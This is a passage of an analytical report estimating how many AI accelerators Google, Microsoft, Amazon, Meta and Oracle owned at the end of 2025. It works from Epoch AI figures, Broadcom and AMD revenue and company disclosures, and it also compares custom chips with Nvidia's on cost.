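SemiAnalysis has reported that hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do. Suppose other customers pay a price P, hyperscalers pay P(1 − d), and hyperscalers buy a fraction h of the chips. The average price is then:

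hP(1 − d) + (1 − h)P = P(1 − hd)

Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price shows how many more chips they get per dollar than the average customer:

factor = P(1 − hd) ÷ P(1 − d) = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50%, a 5% discount gives a factor of about 1.03 and a 10% discount about 1.06. The factor is smaller than the discount alone would suggest because hyperscalers' purchases also lower the average price. Nvidia reports shares of revenue, while h is a share of chips, but using the revenue share for h barely changes the result.

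Microsoft's Hopper purchases in 2024 show how the calculation works. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers that year. Treating all of them as full-speed versions, and taking a discount of 7.5%:

- Microsoft's share before the discount: 21% × 2.7 million = 567,000 chips
- Discount factor: (1 − 0.5 × 0.075) ÷ (1 − 0.075) = 1.04
- Microsoft's purchases: 567,000 × 1.04 = about 590,000 chips

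That is about a fifth more than Omdia's 485,000. The discount explains little of the difference, since changing it from 5% to 10% would add only 17,000 chips. An error in Bloomberg's estimate of Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue would matter much more, because each percentage point changes the total by about 28,000 chips.

Sales to China introduce another small error. Epoch AI assumes that a hyperscaler's share of all data-center revenue equals its share of revenue from full-speed chips. In the quarter ending April 2025, Nvidia received $4.6 billion, or 12% of its data-center revenue, from slower Hopper products for China. A hyperscaler with 21% of all data-center revenue that quarter would have had about 24% of the rest. In quarters like that one, the method underestimates how many chips hyperscalers bought.

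### Microsoft's fleet

Most of Microsoft's 3.4 million H100e come from recent purchases of Nvidia chips. Microsoft bought roughly 590,000 Hoppers in 2024, and Epoch AI's figures imply that it bought about 1.4 million H100e more from Nvidia in the first nine months of 2025. A later section covers its AMD accelerators and its own chip, Maia.

Omdia and Bloomberg both ranked Microsoft as Nvidia's largest customer in 2024 by a wide margin, and The Information reported the same from sources at Nvidia. The evidence for 2025 is weaker, because Epoch AI kept Microsoft's share at 21% while Nvidia's data-center revenue grew by 68%. At that share, Microsoft would have spent about $41 billion on Nvidia products, or 37% of its $110 billion capex. At the 18% share suggested by the capex model, it would have spent $35 billion, or 32%. Both amounts are plausible for a company that also has to pay for buildings,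 power equipment and ordinary servers.

Microsoft ranks second whichever share is right. If its share had been 18% in every year, its fleet would be about 2.9 million H100e, still more than Amazon's 2.5 million. Neither estimate of Microsoft's fleet includes the accelerators it rents from neoclouds.

### Oracle's fleet

Oracle owned just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and most of its growth was recent. In October 2022 Nvidia announced that Oracle would add "tens of thousands" of A100s and H100s. Nvidia sold more than a million GPUs in 2023, so an order of that size suggests Oracle took at least a few percent of them. Omdia's count of 125,000 Hoppers for Oracle implies that it accounted for about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024, but Epoch AI's evidence includes no other analyst estimate to check this against.

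Oracle's capex rose from about $7 billion in 2023 to $11 billion in 2024, and then to $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025. It had prepared for this growth by leasing more than 2 gigawatts of US data-center capacity between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company, according to SemiAnalysis. Most of that capacity still had to be built, so the leases indicate Oracle's plans better than its fleet at the time.

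Microsoft, Meta and Oracle's capex in 2025 was in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1. If each had spent the same fraction of its capex on Nvidia products, Oracle would have accounted for about 6% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Epoch AI raised this estimate to 7–8% because Oracle spends most of its capex on equipment. At that share, Oracle would have spent about $15 billion on Nvidia products and had $20 billion of capex left for everything else. It could therefore have bought more Nvidia chips than Epoch AI estimates, but Nvidia's total revenue from hyperscalers limits how much higher Oracle's share could be without lowering another company's.

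Epoch AI also compared the estimate with Abilene, Oracle's largest data-center project in 2025. A share of 7–8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of the year. Epoch AI's ownership method puts about 250,000 H100e at Abilene by September, or half of those purchases. The first building, the only one fully operational by then, would account for a quarter. Either fraction is believable, because Oracle also rents chips to other customers, including ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The comparison rules out a fleet much smaller than Epoch AI's estimate, but a considerably larger one would be hard to detect.

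## How many TPUs does Google have?

Google had about 6 million TPUs at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they had the computing power of about 3.7 million H100s (90% interval: 3.1 to 4.5 million), and that Google's Nvidia chips added the equivalent of about 1.2 million more.

### Why the fleet was hard to see

According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), Google put its first TPUs into production in 2016 and began renting them to cloud customers in 2018, but it kept most of them for its own work. It sold almost none until 2026, so TPUs did not appear in any chipmaker's list of customers, and counts of GPUs left them out. Omdia's estimates ranked Google fourth in purchases of Hopper GPUs in 2024, behind Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

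The best evidence is Broadcom's quarterly AI revenue, which outsiders can use to estimate how many TPUs Google bought. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture. Broadcom turns that design into a chip that a factory can make, orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google.

### From Broadcom's revenue to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI first works out how much Google spent with Broadcom. Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking equipment as well as custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs. Its executives have said that XPUs make up roughly 65–70% of the total. In fiscal 2024, that was $8–8.5 billion out of $12.2 billion. Meta, the other main XPU customer, reported spending about $1 billion that year, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

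Epoch AI has no such figure for Meta for fiscal 2025, so it estimates Google's spending on TPUs using three rougher methods. If that spending grew as fast as Google's capex, it reached $12–13 billion. If Google accounted for 90% of XPU revenue, it spent about $12 billion. The third method uses other analysts' estimates, which range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

The next step is the price of a chip. Epoch AI adds up what Broadcom pays for the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

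price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A seventh-generation TPU, which Google calls Ironwood, costs about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin it would sell for $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000. The margin is uncertain, and Epoch AI allows for 50% to 65%. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and in early 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion that it was only 45–50%.

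Finally, Epoch AI estimates which TPU generations Google was buying in each quarter. Nvidia sells old and new chips side by side for several quarters, but TPU production tends to switch quickly from one generation to the next. There are two lines of succession, one for cheaper chips designed mainly for running models, such as the v5e and v6e, and one for larger training chips, such as the v5p and v7.

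For Broadcom's fiscal 2025, which ended on November 2, 2025, the calculation looks roughly like this:

- Broadcom's AI revenue: $20 billion
- XPUs, at 65%: $13 billion
- Google's part: about $12 billion
- Chips, at an average of $4,400: about 2.7 million
- Computing power, at an average of 0.86 H100e per chip: about 2.3 million H100e

The averages come from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. They imply more chips at a lower price than Epoch's rounder 2025 figure of about 2 million TPUs at $6,000 each.

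The following totals add up the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's sales table from its start in late 2022 to November 2, 2025. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

| Generation | Median price to Google | H100e per chip | Chips | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 and v4i | $3,400 and $2,300 | 0.14 and 0.07 | 0.29 million | 0.04 million |
| v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | 2.36 million | 0.47 million |
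| v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | 0.66 million | 0.31 million |
| v6e (Trillium) | $4,100 | 0.93 | 2.26 million | 2.10 million |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $12,000 | 2.33 | 0.08 million | 0.19 million |
| **Total** | | | **5.66 million** | **3.10 million** |

The remaining 0.6 million H100e in the end-of-year figure would be TPUs that Google bought in November and December. That is about 260,000 chips if all were Ironwoods, or 650,000 if all were v6e's, so Google had between 5.9 and 6.3 million TPUs by the end of the year.

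### The input that matters most

The answer depends most on the mix of TPU generations. One million dollars buys about 370 v5e chips, which provide 74 H100e, or 244 v6e chips, which provide 226 H100e. Shifting spending from v5e to v6e therefore triples the computing power it buys without changing Broadcom's revenue. An error in the margin matters less. If the margin were 50% instead of 60%, every TPU would cost a fifth less and Google would have 25% more of them.

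In January 2026, after experts commented on its model, Epoch AI changed the mix by assuming faster transitions to new generations. It also assumed slightly lower margins. According to its *Changelog*, these changes raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5%. Under the old model, the total in the table would be about 2.3 million H100e, well below the bottom of the interval that Epoch AI now gives for the end of the year.

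Broadcom and Google publish little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with analysts and TPU experts. The interval accounts for this uncertainty, but its accuracy depends on how well Epoch AI can judge how wrong those people might be.

Google may not have installed all of these chips. Patel and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Google couldn't deploy TPUs as fast as it wanted, mainly because it lacked power. They blamed slow contracting, since Google can take up to three years to sign a master agreement with a new data-center supplier.

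### The mistaken figure of 3.8 million TPUs

Google's TPUs were equivalent to an estimated 3.8 million H100s, a figure that some press reports mistook for the number of TPUs. The number of physical chips was more than 50% higher. The average TPU in Google's fleet at the end of 2025 had only about 0.6 times the peak speed of an H100, because more than 2 million of the chips were v5es.

An earlier chart seems to contain the same mistake. Voronoi, a data graphics site, credited Google with 1.24 million H100e in mid-2024, "including 320,000 custom TPUs". Epoch AI's current table implies that Google had bought about 2.1 million TPUs by then, so 320,000 is far too low to be a chip count.

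With newer chips, reading H100e as a chip count instead overstates how many TPUs Broadcom ships, because one Ironwood equals 2.3 H100e.

### Older estimates and other analysts' prices

Epoch AI has substantially revised its estimates of Google's fleet. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reported an early Epoch estimate of at least 600,000 H100e of TPUs. Voronoi used Epoch's data for its mid-2024 total of 1.24 million H100e, which includes Nvidia chips. Epoch's current figures imply a mid-2024 total of about 0.7 million, of which TPUs provide 0.47 million. The early work was right that Google probably had the most compute, but it seems to have overestimated the total by more than two-thirds.

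Independent totals for the end of 2025 are hard to find. SemiAnalysis estimates TPU shipments by quarter but sells the figures to clients. Prices are easier to compare. One semiconductor research firm's price estimates for the v5e, v5p and v6e were all within about 10% of Epoch AI's. For Ironwood, the same firm estimated $8,000, while The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) reported a UBS range of $10,500–15,000 for TPUs, almost the same as Epoch AI's range for Ironwood.

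The disagreement over Ironwood's price hardly affects the 2025 total, because Google had received so few of the chips. It matters much more for 2026, because the same spending would buy 50% more Ironwoods at $8,000 each than at $12,000.

### TPU shipments in 2026

Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended around the start of August. Somala and You estimate that this was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, and that their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e. The average chip got faster as Ironwood replaced the v6e and Broadcom began shipping the TPU 8i, Ironwood's successor for running models.

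Broadcom's quarterly revenue is consistent with a figure of 800,000 TPUs. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts its AI revenue for the quarter at $16.7 billion, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Tan as saying that XPUs made up 73% of it, or $12.2 billion. If each TPU cost $12,000, the price of an Ironwood, 800,000 of them would cost $9.6 billion. That would leave $2.6 billion for Broadcom's other XPUs, including the first accelerators it shipped for OpenAI.

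Supply-chain forecasts for 2026 started too low. They rose from about 2 million TPUs to about 4 million, according to Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, and UBS forecast 3.7 million. Broadcom expected its AI revenue to grow by 30% in the following quarter. If TPU shipments grew at the same rate and then stayed level until December, Broadcom would ship a little over 3 million in the calendar year, which is closer to the later forecasts than to the earlier ones.

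Forecasts for later years differ more. For 2027, TrendForce cited a report forecasting 5 million TPUs, while Duprey (2026) said volume could reach 8.8 million. TechSpot reported a forecast by Fubon, a Taiwanese financial firm, that Google would deploy 12–15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028. The other forecasts put production of all TPUs in 2028 at 7 million.

### Why Broadcom's sales no longer equal Google's purchases

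Anthropic now buys some TPUs directly from Broadcom. By the third fiscal quarter of 2026, Broadcom was delivering Ironwood "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google", but it didn't say how many each received. Adding all 2 million H100e to Google's fleet would therefore overstate its growth.

Direct sales also make it harder to choose the price by which to divide Broadcom's revenue. Patel and colleagues valued 400,000 Ironwoods for Anthropic at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip, which is twice the price of the chip alone because the racks contain other equipment. Dividing rack revenue by the price of a bare chip would therefore give twice the number of TPUs Broadcom had sold.

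Google has added a second supplier, the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek, which is responsible for the TPU 8t, the companion to Broadcom's 8i. An estimate based only on Broadcom's accounts will miss MediaTek's chips. The omission was probably small in the third quarter, when Tan said Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's chip, though he has an interest in making his competitor look slow.

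Counting Anthropic's chips overstates Google's fleet and leaving out MediaTek's understates it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. To correct the second, analysts will need a separate estimate of MediaTek's TPU revenue, prices and margin.

Further changes will make the work harder:

- Broadcom has agreed to design and supply TPUs through 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, but it won't be the only supplier. Liu (2026), in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, expects several companies to work on the tenth generation.
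- Marvell, another American chip designer, signed an agreement in July 2026 to develop custom chips for Google, as DIGITIMES's *Google、Marvell長約先擋博通 聯發科短期影響相對有限* (2026) reported from a securities filing.
- Google is shortening the time between TPU generations to six months, according to Lin (2026), in *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months*. Analysts will have to guess the mix of generations more often, and that is already the weakest part of the estimate.

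### Does peak speed give TPUs too much credit or too little?

No chip runs at its peak speed for long. If TPUs get closer to their peak than GPUs do, Google's 3.7 million H100e of TPUs provides more usable compute than Nvidia GPUs with the same H100e total.

Patel and colleagues argue that TPUs get closer to their advertised peak in training than Nvidia's chips do. Nvidia calculates its advertised peaks from the highest clock speed a chip can reach, even if the chip can't sustain it. In tests built to push the chips as hard as possible, Hopper reached only about 80% of its peak and Blackwell between 70% and 80%. Google had less reason to inflate its TPU specifications because it used the chips mostly in-house. In real training, Nvidia chips typically achieve about 30% of their peak. Patel and colleagues believe that skilled teams can reach 40% on Google's Ironwood TPU, though they don't report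 a measurement. At 40%, a TPU H100e would do a third more work than a GPU H100e.

GPUs have the advantage in memory, at least over the fleet Google had in 2025. About two-thirds of the computing power in the table comes from the v6e, which has two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with five in the H100 and six in the H200. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to read large amounts of data from memory for every word, so a v6e can spend much of its time waiting for data. H100e therefore probably overstates Google's capacity for that work.

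*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports the first third-party measurements of a model running on Ironwood. The tests used Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, in 8-bit arithmetic. When each user received 20 tokens (pieces of words) per second, an Ironwood chip produced a total of 9,364 tokens per second and a B200 produced 8,903. The two chips have nearly the same peak speed, so H100e predicted their relative throughput to within about 5%.

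Nvidia's chips were faster at most other settings. Unlike Blackwell, Ironwood can't do 4-bit arithmetic directly, and Nvidia keeps its lead when developers accept the lower quality that comes with shorter numbers. Google had tuned the TPU software for this one model, so results for others could be worse. Software improvements could speed up TPUs, because Google hadn't yet given outside customers an optimized version of a technique it uses internally, which uses different chips to read a prompt and write the answer.

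Ironwood has a clearer advantage in cost. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood and $0.222 on a B200, even though the B200 is faster. Patel and colleagues put Google's full cost of owning and running an Ironwood about 44% below that of a GB200. *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year* (Liu, 2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said servers with Google's own chips earn back their cost in less than a year, half the time for its AI servers overall. Kurian sells access to those servers, and the claim depends on what Google charges for them. Low costs help explain how Google could afford the largest fleet.

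### Google's Nvidia chips

Google's Nvidia chips alone total 1.2 million H100e, more than Oracle's entire fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounts for 8–9% of Nvidia's data-center sales, which implies that it acquired about 0.1 million H100e by the end of 2023, another 0.3 million in 2024 and 0.8 million in 2025.

This estimate is less certain than the one for TPUs. Google reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s, which would provide about 1 million H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of Google's Nvidia purchases in 2025, so the estimate may be too low if Google received the whole order. Epoch AI's range for Google's share in 2025 is 5% to 15%, which would give Google a total of about 0.8 million to 1.7 million H100e.

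Google needs Nvidia chips for its cloud business, not for training its main models; it trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs. Nvidia's chips are still the most popular among companies that rent accelerators, and many of those companies use software written for Nvidia hardware. In September 2026, Google was still testing a version of its TPU software that would work directly with PyTorch, the framework most developers use to write their models. A cloud company without Nvidia chips would lose customers who didn't want to adapt their programs.

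Epoch AI also cites an industry analyst who claimed that a TPU shortage had forced Google to buy many GPUs. This claim is harder to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' account that power was Google's main constraint, because GPUs need power too.

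## How many chips other than Nvidia's do Amazon, Microsoft and Meta run?

Amazon had about 1.4 million of its own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with a combined computing power equal to roughly 0.9 million H100s. Meta owned AMD accelerators equivalent to about 460,000 H100s, plus hundreds of thousands of much weaker chips of its own design. Microsoft probably had AMD accelerators equivalent to around 275,000 H100s. It also makes a chip called Maia, but outsiders know little about how many it has installed.

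### Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia

Amazon announced on February 5, 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". The conversion is simple:

1.4 million × (1,299 ÷ 1,979) = 0.92 million H100e

Epoch AI uses 1.4 million chips as its estimate for the end of 2025, with a margin of perhaps 10%. Amazon's announcement said the chips had "landed", which could mean either delivered or running, and it came five weeks after the year ended. Amazon's executives also said "over 1.4 million" on their earnings call, so the figure is a minimum, though probably close to the actual number.

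Earlier forecasts agree with Amazon's figure. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024, which implies roughly 0.3 million chips in 2024 and a two-year total of about 1.4 million. Epoch AI's model based on Project Rainier matches less closely. Its median was 1.9 million chips, and Amazon's figure is near the bottom of its 1.3–2.7 million interval.

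Amazon also has older chips, the first Trainium and Inferentia, a line designed for running models. Estimates of how many of these it added in 2024 range from 200,000, based on a SemiAnalysis chart, to about 1 million, based on Omdia's count of all Amazon's AI chips. Each is about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, so even the higher estimate adds only 0.2 million H100e.

Epoch AI leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. Morgan Stanley had forecast about 180,000 Trainium3 chips for that year, but it was counting them at a production stage well before delivery. Amazon says the first shipments were at the start of 2026, so few chips could have reached data centers by the end of December.

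Amazon's more recent figures combine its own chips with Nvidia's. After the first quarter of 2026, Converge Digest reported that Amazon had deployed over 2.1 million AI chips in a year, more than half of them Trainiums. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is about 2.25 million a year, only slightly more than the earlier figure, although Amazon had raised its capex plan for 2026 to $220 billion from the $128 billion it spent in 2025. Newer chips are larger and more expensive, so computing power can still grow fast when the rate of installation is steady. If half the chips installed at this rate in 2026 are Trainiums, Amazon will end the year with about 2.5 million Trainium2s and Trainium3s.

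Revenue is less useful for counting Trainiums. In *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, Schultz puts the annual run rate of Amazon's chip business above $25 billion, but that includes Graviton, an ordinary server processor, and Nitro, which handles networking and security. Jassy has said the figure would be about $50 billion if the business sold its chips to Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and to other companies. Amazon also reports more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium from customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These customers have promised to pay for computing over several years, but the commitments don't specify how many chips Amazon will install.

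*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 to outside companies in 2027. Analysts will then have to separate the chips Amazon keeps from those it sells, as they already must for TPUs.

### Meta's MTIA and AMD chips

Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, which it develops with Broadcom. MTIA stands for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, but Meta has used the chips mainly to run the recommendation models that choose posts and advertisements. In late 2025, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*, only Google and AWS had widely deployed their own training chips, and Meta's training versions weren't ready.

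Epoch AI excludes MTIA from its totals because the chips add little computing power. Meta had only recently launched the MTIA 300 when it made its disclosure, so most of the deployed chips were probably MTIA 100s and 200s, each with a small fraction of an H100's speed. If Meta had 500,000 chips, each a fifth as fast as an H100, they would add 100,000 H100e, or about 4%, to its estimated fleet. Meta's spending also suggests that the program is small. It paid Broadcom roughly $1 billion in 2024, while Epoch AI's estimates imply that it spent around $13 billion on Nvidia products.

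Meta's 2026 agreement with Broadcom covers 3 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2028. If these chips are as efficient as Google's recent TPUs, they would provide about 3 million H100e, more than Meta's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Newer chips should provide more computing power per gigawatt, but Meta could still change the 3-gigawatt plan.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in selling accelerators to other companies, contributes much more to Meta's present total. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta had 458,000 H100e of AMD chips (90% interval: 344,000 to 614,000) and 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips, so AMD provided about a fifth of Meta's computing power. In February 2026 Meta agreed to deploy up to 6 gigawatts more of AMD's accelerators over several years.

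### Microsoft's Maia and AMD chips

Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in November 2023. The next, Maia 200, slipped from 2025 to January 2026. The delay helps explain why The Next Platform described Microsoft as still working on Maia when Amazon already had about a million Trainium2s.

Epoch AI accepts that Microsoft has deployed some Maias but doesn't estimate how many. It believes the chip families it leaves out, including Maia and MTIA, together probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute. That limit doesn't narrow the range for Microsoft much, since 10% of the world total would be about 2 million H100e. Microsoft's heavy spending on Nvidia chips is better evidence that it has few Maias, since such spending would be odd for a company with a large supply of its own chips.

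Microsoft's AMD fleet is easier to estimate, though only roughly. Omdia's figures for 2024 imply that Microsoft bought about three-fifths as many of AMD's main accelerators as Meta did. If that ratio held in 2025, Microsoft's AMD chips would total about 275,000 H100e, or 8% of its fleet.

### How analysts divide AMD's sales

Estimates for AMD's customers start from a less certain total than those for Nvidia's. AMD reports revenue from its Instinct accelerators and ordinary server processors together, as data-center revenue. It disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, but for 2025 Epoch AI had to infer Instinct's share of data-center revenue from executives' comments. It estimates that the share fell to about 30% in the second quarter, when demand was weak and new export rules blocked sales to China, and recovered to between 40% and 53% in the third. Epoch AI then divides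 Instinct revenue by estimated chip prices to estimate the number of chips. Some of those prices are very uncertain. Its range for one 2025 model, the MI325X, is $10,000 to $20,000.

Epoch AI assigns the chips to buyers mostly using a single breakdown by Omdia, which covers only the MI300X in 2024. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 50% of those chips, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. It named only four large customers and may have missed sales to smaller ones. Epoch AI treats the shares for Meta and Microsoft as high-end estimates because it would be unusual for two buyers to take 80% of a product like this. It assigns another 2024 model, the MI300A, to other buyers because most of those chips went into scientific supercomputers such as El Capitan.

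For 2025, Epoch AI subtracts the chips that AMD sold to China. AMD disclosed $390 million of these sales, or about 32,500 chips at $12,000 each. Epoch AI then applies Omdia's 2024 shares to the remaining accelerators, with wide intervals, such as 30% to 60% for Meta.

This step is weak because AMD's products changed during the year. The MI350 series arrived in the third quarter and soon made up most of AMD's accelerator revenue, but Omdia's breakdown can't show who bought it. The new chips also account for much of the computing power AMD shipped. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, AMD shipped 226,000 H100e, slightly more than Amazon's 221,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Meta would have received 113,000 of that with a 50% share and 68,000 with a 30% share.

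In 2025 Oracle announced one cluster of 30,000 MI355Xs and another of 50,000 MI450Xs, the second due by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI considers these plans broadly consistent with a share of about 10%, which would give Oracle around 90,000 H100e of AMD chips. The plans are only a partial check on that share, because AMD sold no MI450Xs in 2025.

Google and Amazon don't seem to buy many of AMD's accelerators. Both considered renting them out through their clouds but decided against it because cloud customers showed little interest.

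### Why companies build their own chips

The main reason is price. Nvidia's chip prices include a large profit. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while Nvidia's chief executive said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. The table compares what owners pay for the same peak computing power, using Epoch AI's price estimates and a SemiAnalysis figure for Trainium2.

| Chip | Cost to owner | H100e per chip | Cost per H100e |
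|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv7 | about $12,000 | 2.33 | about $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 0.66 | about $6,100 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.53 | $13,000–17,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200, in 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 1 | $22,000–30,000 |

Trainium2 costs Amazon less than half as much per H100e as a GB200 would, because Amazon bought its chip designer, Annapurna Labs, in 2015 and pays relatively little to the outside firms that help with the design. The savings don't come from cheaper manufacturing. Nvidia spends less than $3,000 per H100e to make a B200, about half of Amazon's cost for Trainium2.

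The table leaves out the cost of developing a chip, which a company has to spread over the chips it makes. This is a bigger problem for Microsoft than for Amazon. The table also leaves out electricity. A fleet of Trainium2s needs about 60% more power than a Blackwell fleet with the same H100e total, a serious disadvantage where power is scarce.

Tests of running models give a more complete comparison. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis published the first Trainium3 results on AgentX, a benchmark that replays the work of coding agents. Trainium3 did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026), though the Nvidia system began answering sooner. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, found that both Trainium3 and Google's TPUs could match or beat the GB300 on the cost of generating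 text. They attribute Trainium3's advantage to both its design and Amazon's low costs.

The 2.28 is the best result, not an average. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, notes that Amazon submitted the results itself, that they were a preview, and that the comparison omitted Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. AWS says Vera Rubin runs models two and a half times as fast as the GB300, so Trainium3's lead could shrink or disappear, depending on what Vera Rubin costs.

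Software also reduces the savings, because a company that rents Trainiums may have to spend some of that money on engineers. Anthropic runs its models for customers on Trainium2 and Trainium3, but researchers who often change a model's design have found Trainium harder to use. Chen and Patel (2026) tested Trainium3 for a couple of weeks. In *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, they say they like the direction of its software but judge it "nowhere close" to the maturity of Nvidia's.

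Companies also want a supply that doesn't depend on Nvidia. During the widespread H100 shortage in 2023, a company with its own chip would have had an alternative. But having its own chip gives a company only limited protection from shortages, because TSMC makes both Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and both need high-bandwidth memory. Amazon hasn't reduced its Nvidia orders. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said it plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

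There is less evidence on bargaining power. Nvidia had cut H100 prices by September 2024, the same year AMD sold Microsoft the competing MI300X for about $10,000 a chip. Competition may have forced the cut, but the end of the shortage would also explain it. Nvidia also invests in neoclouds, which gives it other buyers and so a way to resist pressure from its largest customers.

### What these chips do to the ranking

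Leaving out every chip that Nvidia didn't make would reorder most of the top five.

| Company | All counted chips, end of 2025 | Nvidia only | Own chips left out of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million H100e | about 1.2 million | none |
| Microsoft | about 3.4 million | about 3.1 million | Maia |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | about 1.5 million | Trainium3 |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | about 1.8 million | MTIA |
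| Oracle | just over 1 million | just under 1 million | none |

Google would drop from first to fourth, Microsoft would lead, and Meta would pass Amazon. Including the missing chips probably wouldn't change the current ranking. Meta is about 0.2 million H100e behind Amazon, so it would need around a million MTIAs, each a fifth as fast as an H100, to catch up. Any Trainium3s that Amazon had received would widen the gap. Microsoft would remain second unless it had about 1.6 million H100e of uncounted Maias.

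Amazon's rank may depend more on its Nvidia chips than on Trainium. Garman claims that AWS has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs, while Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft has twice as much Nvidia computing power as Amazon. Garman was speaking at a sales event and gave no total, but Amazon's count of 2.1 million chips over twelve months is some evidence for his claim. If 1.2 million of them were Trainiums, the other 900,000 came from other makers, presumably mostly Nvidia. At an average of 2 H100e each, they would total 1.8 million H100e, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply that Amazon bought only about 0.8 million H100e from Nvidia in 2025. Part of the difference could arise because Amazon's twelve months ended a quarter later, and Amazon may also have counted smaller GPUs that Epoch AI ignores. If neither explains the difference, Amazon owns about 1 million H100e more than Epoch AI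 estimates and is roughly level with Microsoft.

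## What has Meta disclosed about its GPUs?

Meta has published more figures about its accelerators than any other hyperscaler, so its statements provide a rare check on outside estimates. Most of the figures are plans, and others give the size of a single cluster, a group of accelerators linked by a fast network so that they can work on one job. Few count chips that Meta already had, and none records purchases.

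| Date | What Meta announced | What it was | What Meta said later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Research cluster of 6,080 A100s, growing to 16,000 | Working machine and a plan to expand it | Had 16,000 by October 2023 |
| January and March 2024 | About 350,000 H100s, and nearly 600,000 H100e in all, by the end of the year | Plan | Over 600,000 H100e at some point in 2025 |
| March 2024 | Two clusters of 24,576 H100s | Working machines | Built in late 2023 |
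| Late 2024 | Cluster of over 100,000 H100s | Working machine | Had 129,000 |
| January 2025 | Over 1.3 million GPUs by the end of the year | Plan | No year-end count |
| July 2025 | Prometheus, over 1 gigawatt, in 2026 | Construction project | Under way in September 2025 |
| July 2025 | Hyperion, up to 5 gigawatts | Plan | To start opening in 2028 |
| July 2026 | 1-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas | Plan | |

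### From 16,000 A100s to 129,000 H100s

Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) described a cluster that already had 6,080 A100s, the Nvidia generation before Hopper. Its predecessor, designed in 2017, had 22,000 older V100s. Meta planned to expand the new cluster to 16,000 GPUs during 2022, and *Building a 5-Exaflop Supercomputer for Meta-AI Research*, by Meta engineers Saladi and Bray (2023), gave that number for the finished machine. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed, so the finished cluster provided about 5,000 H100e.

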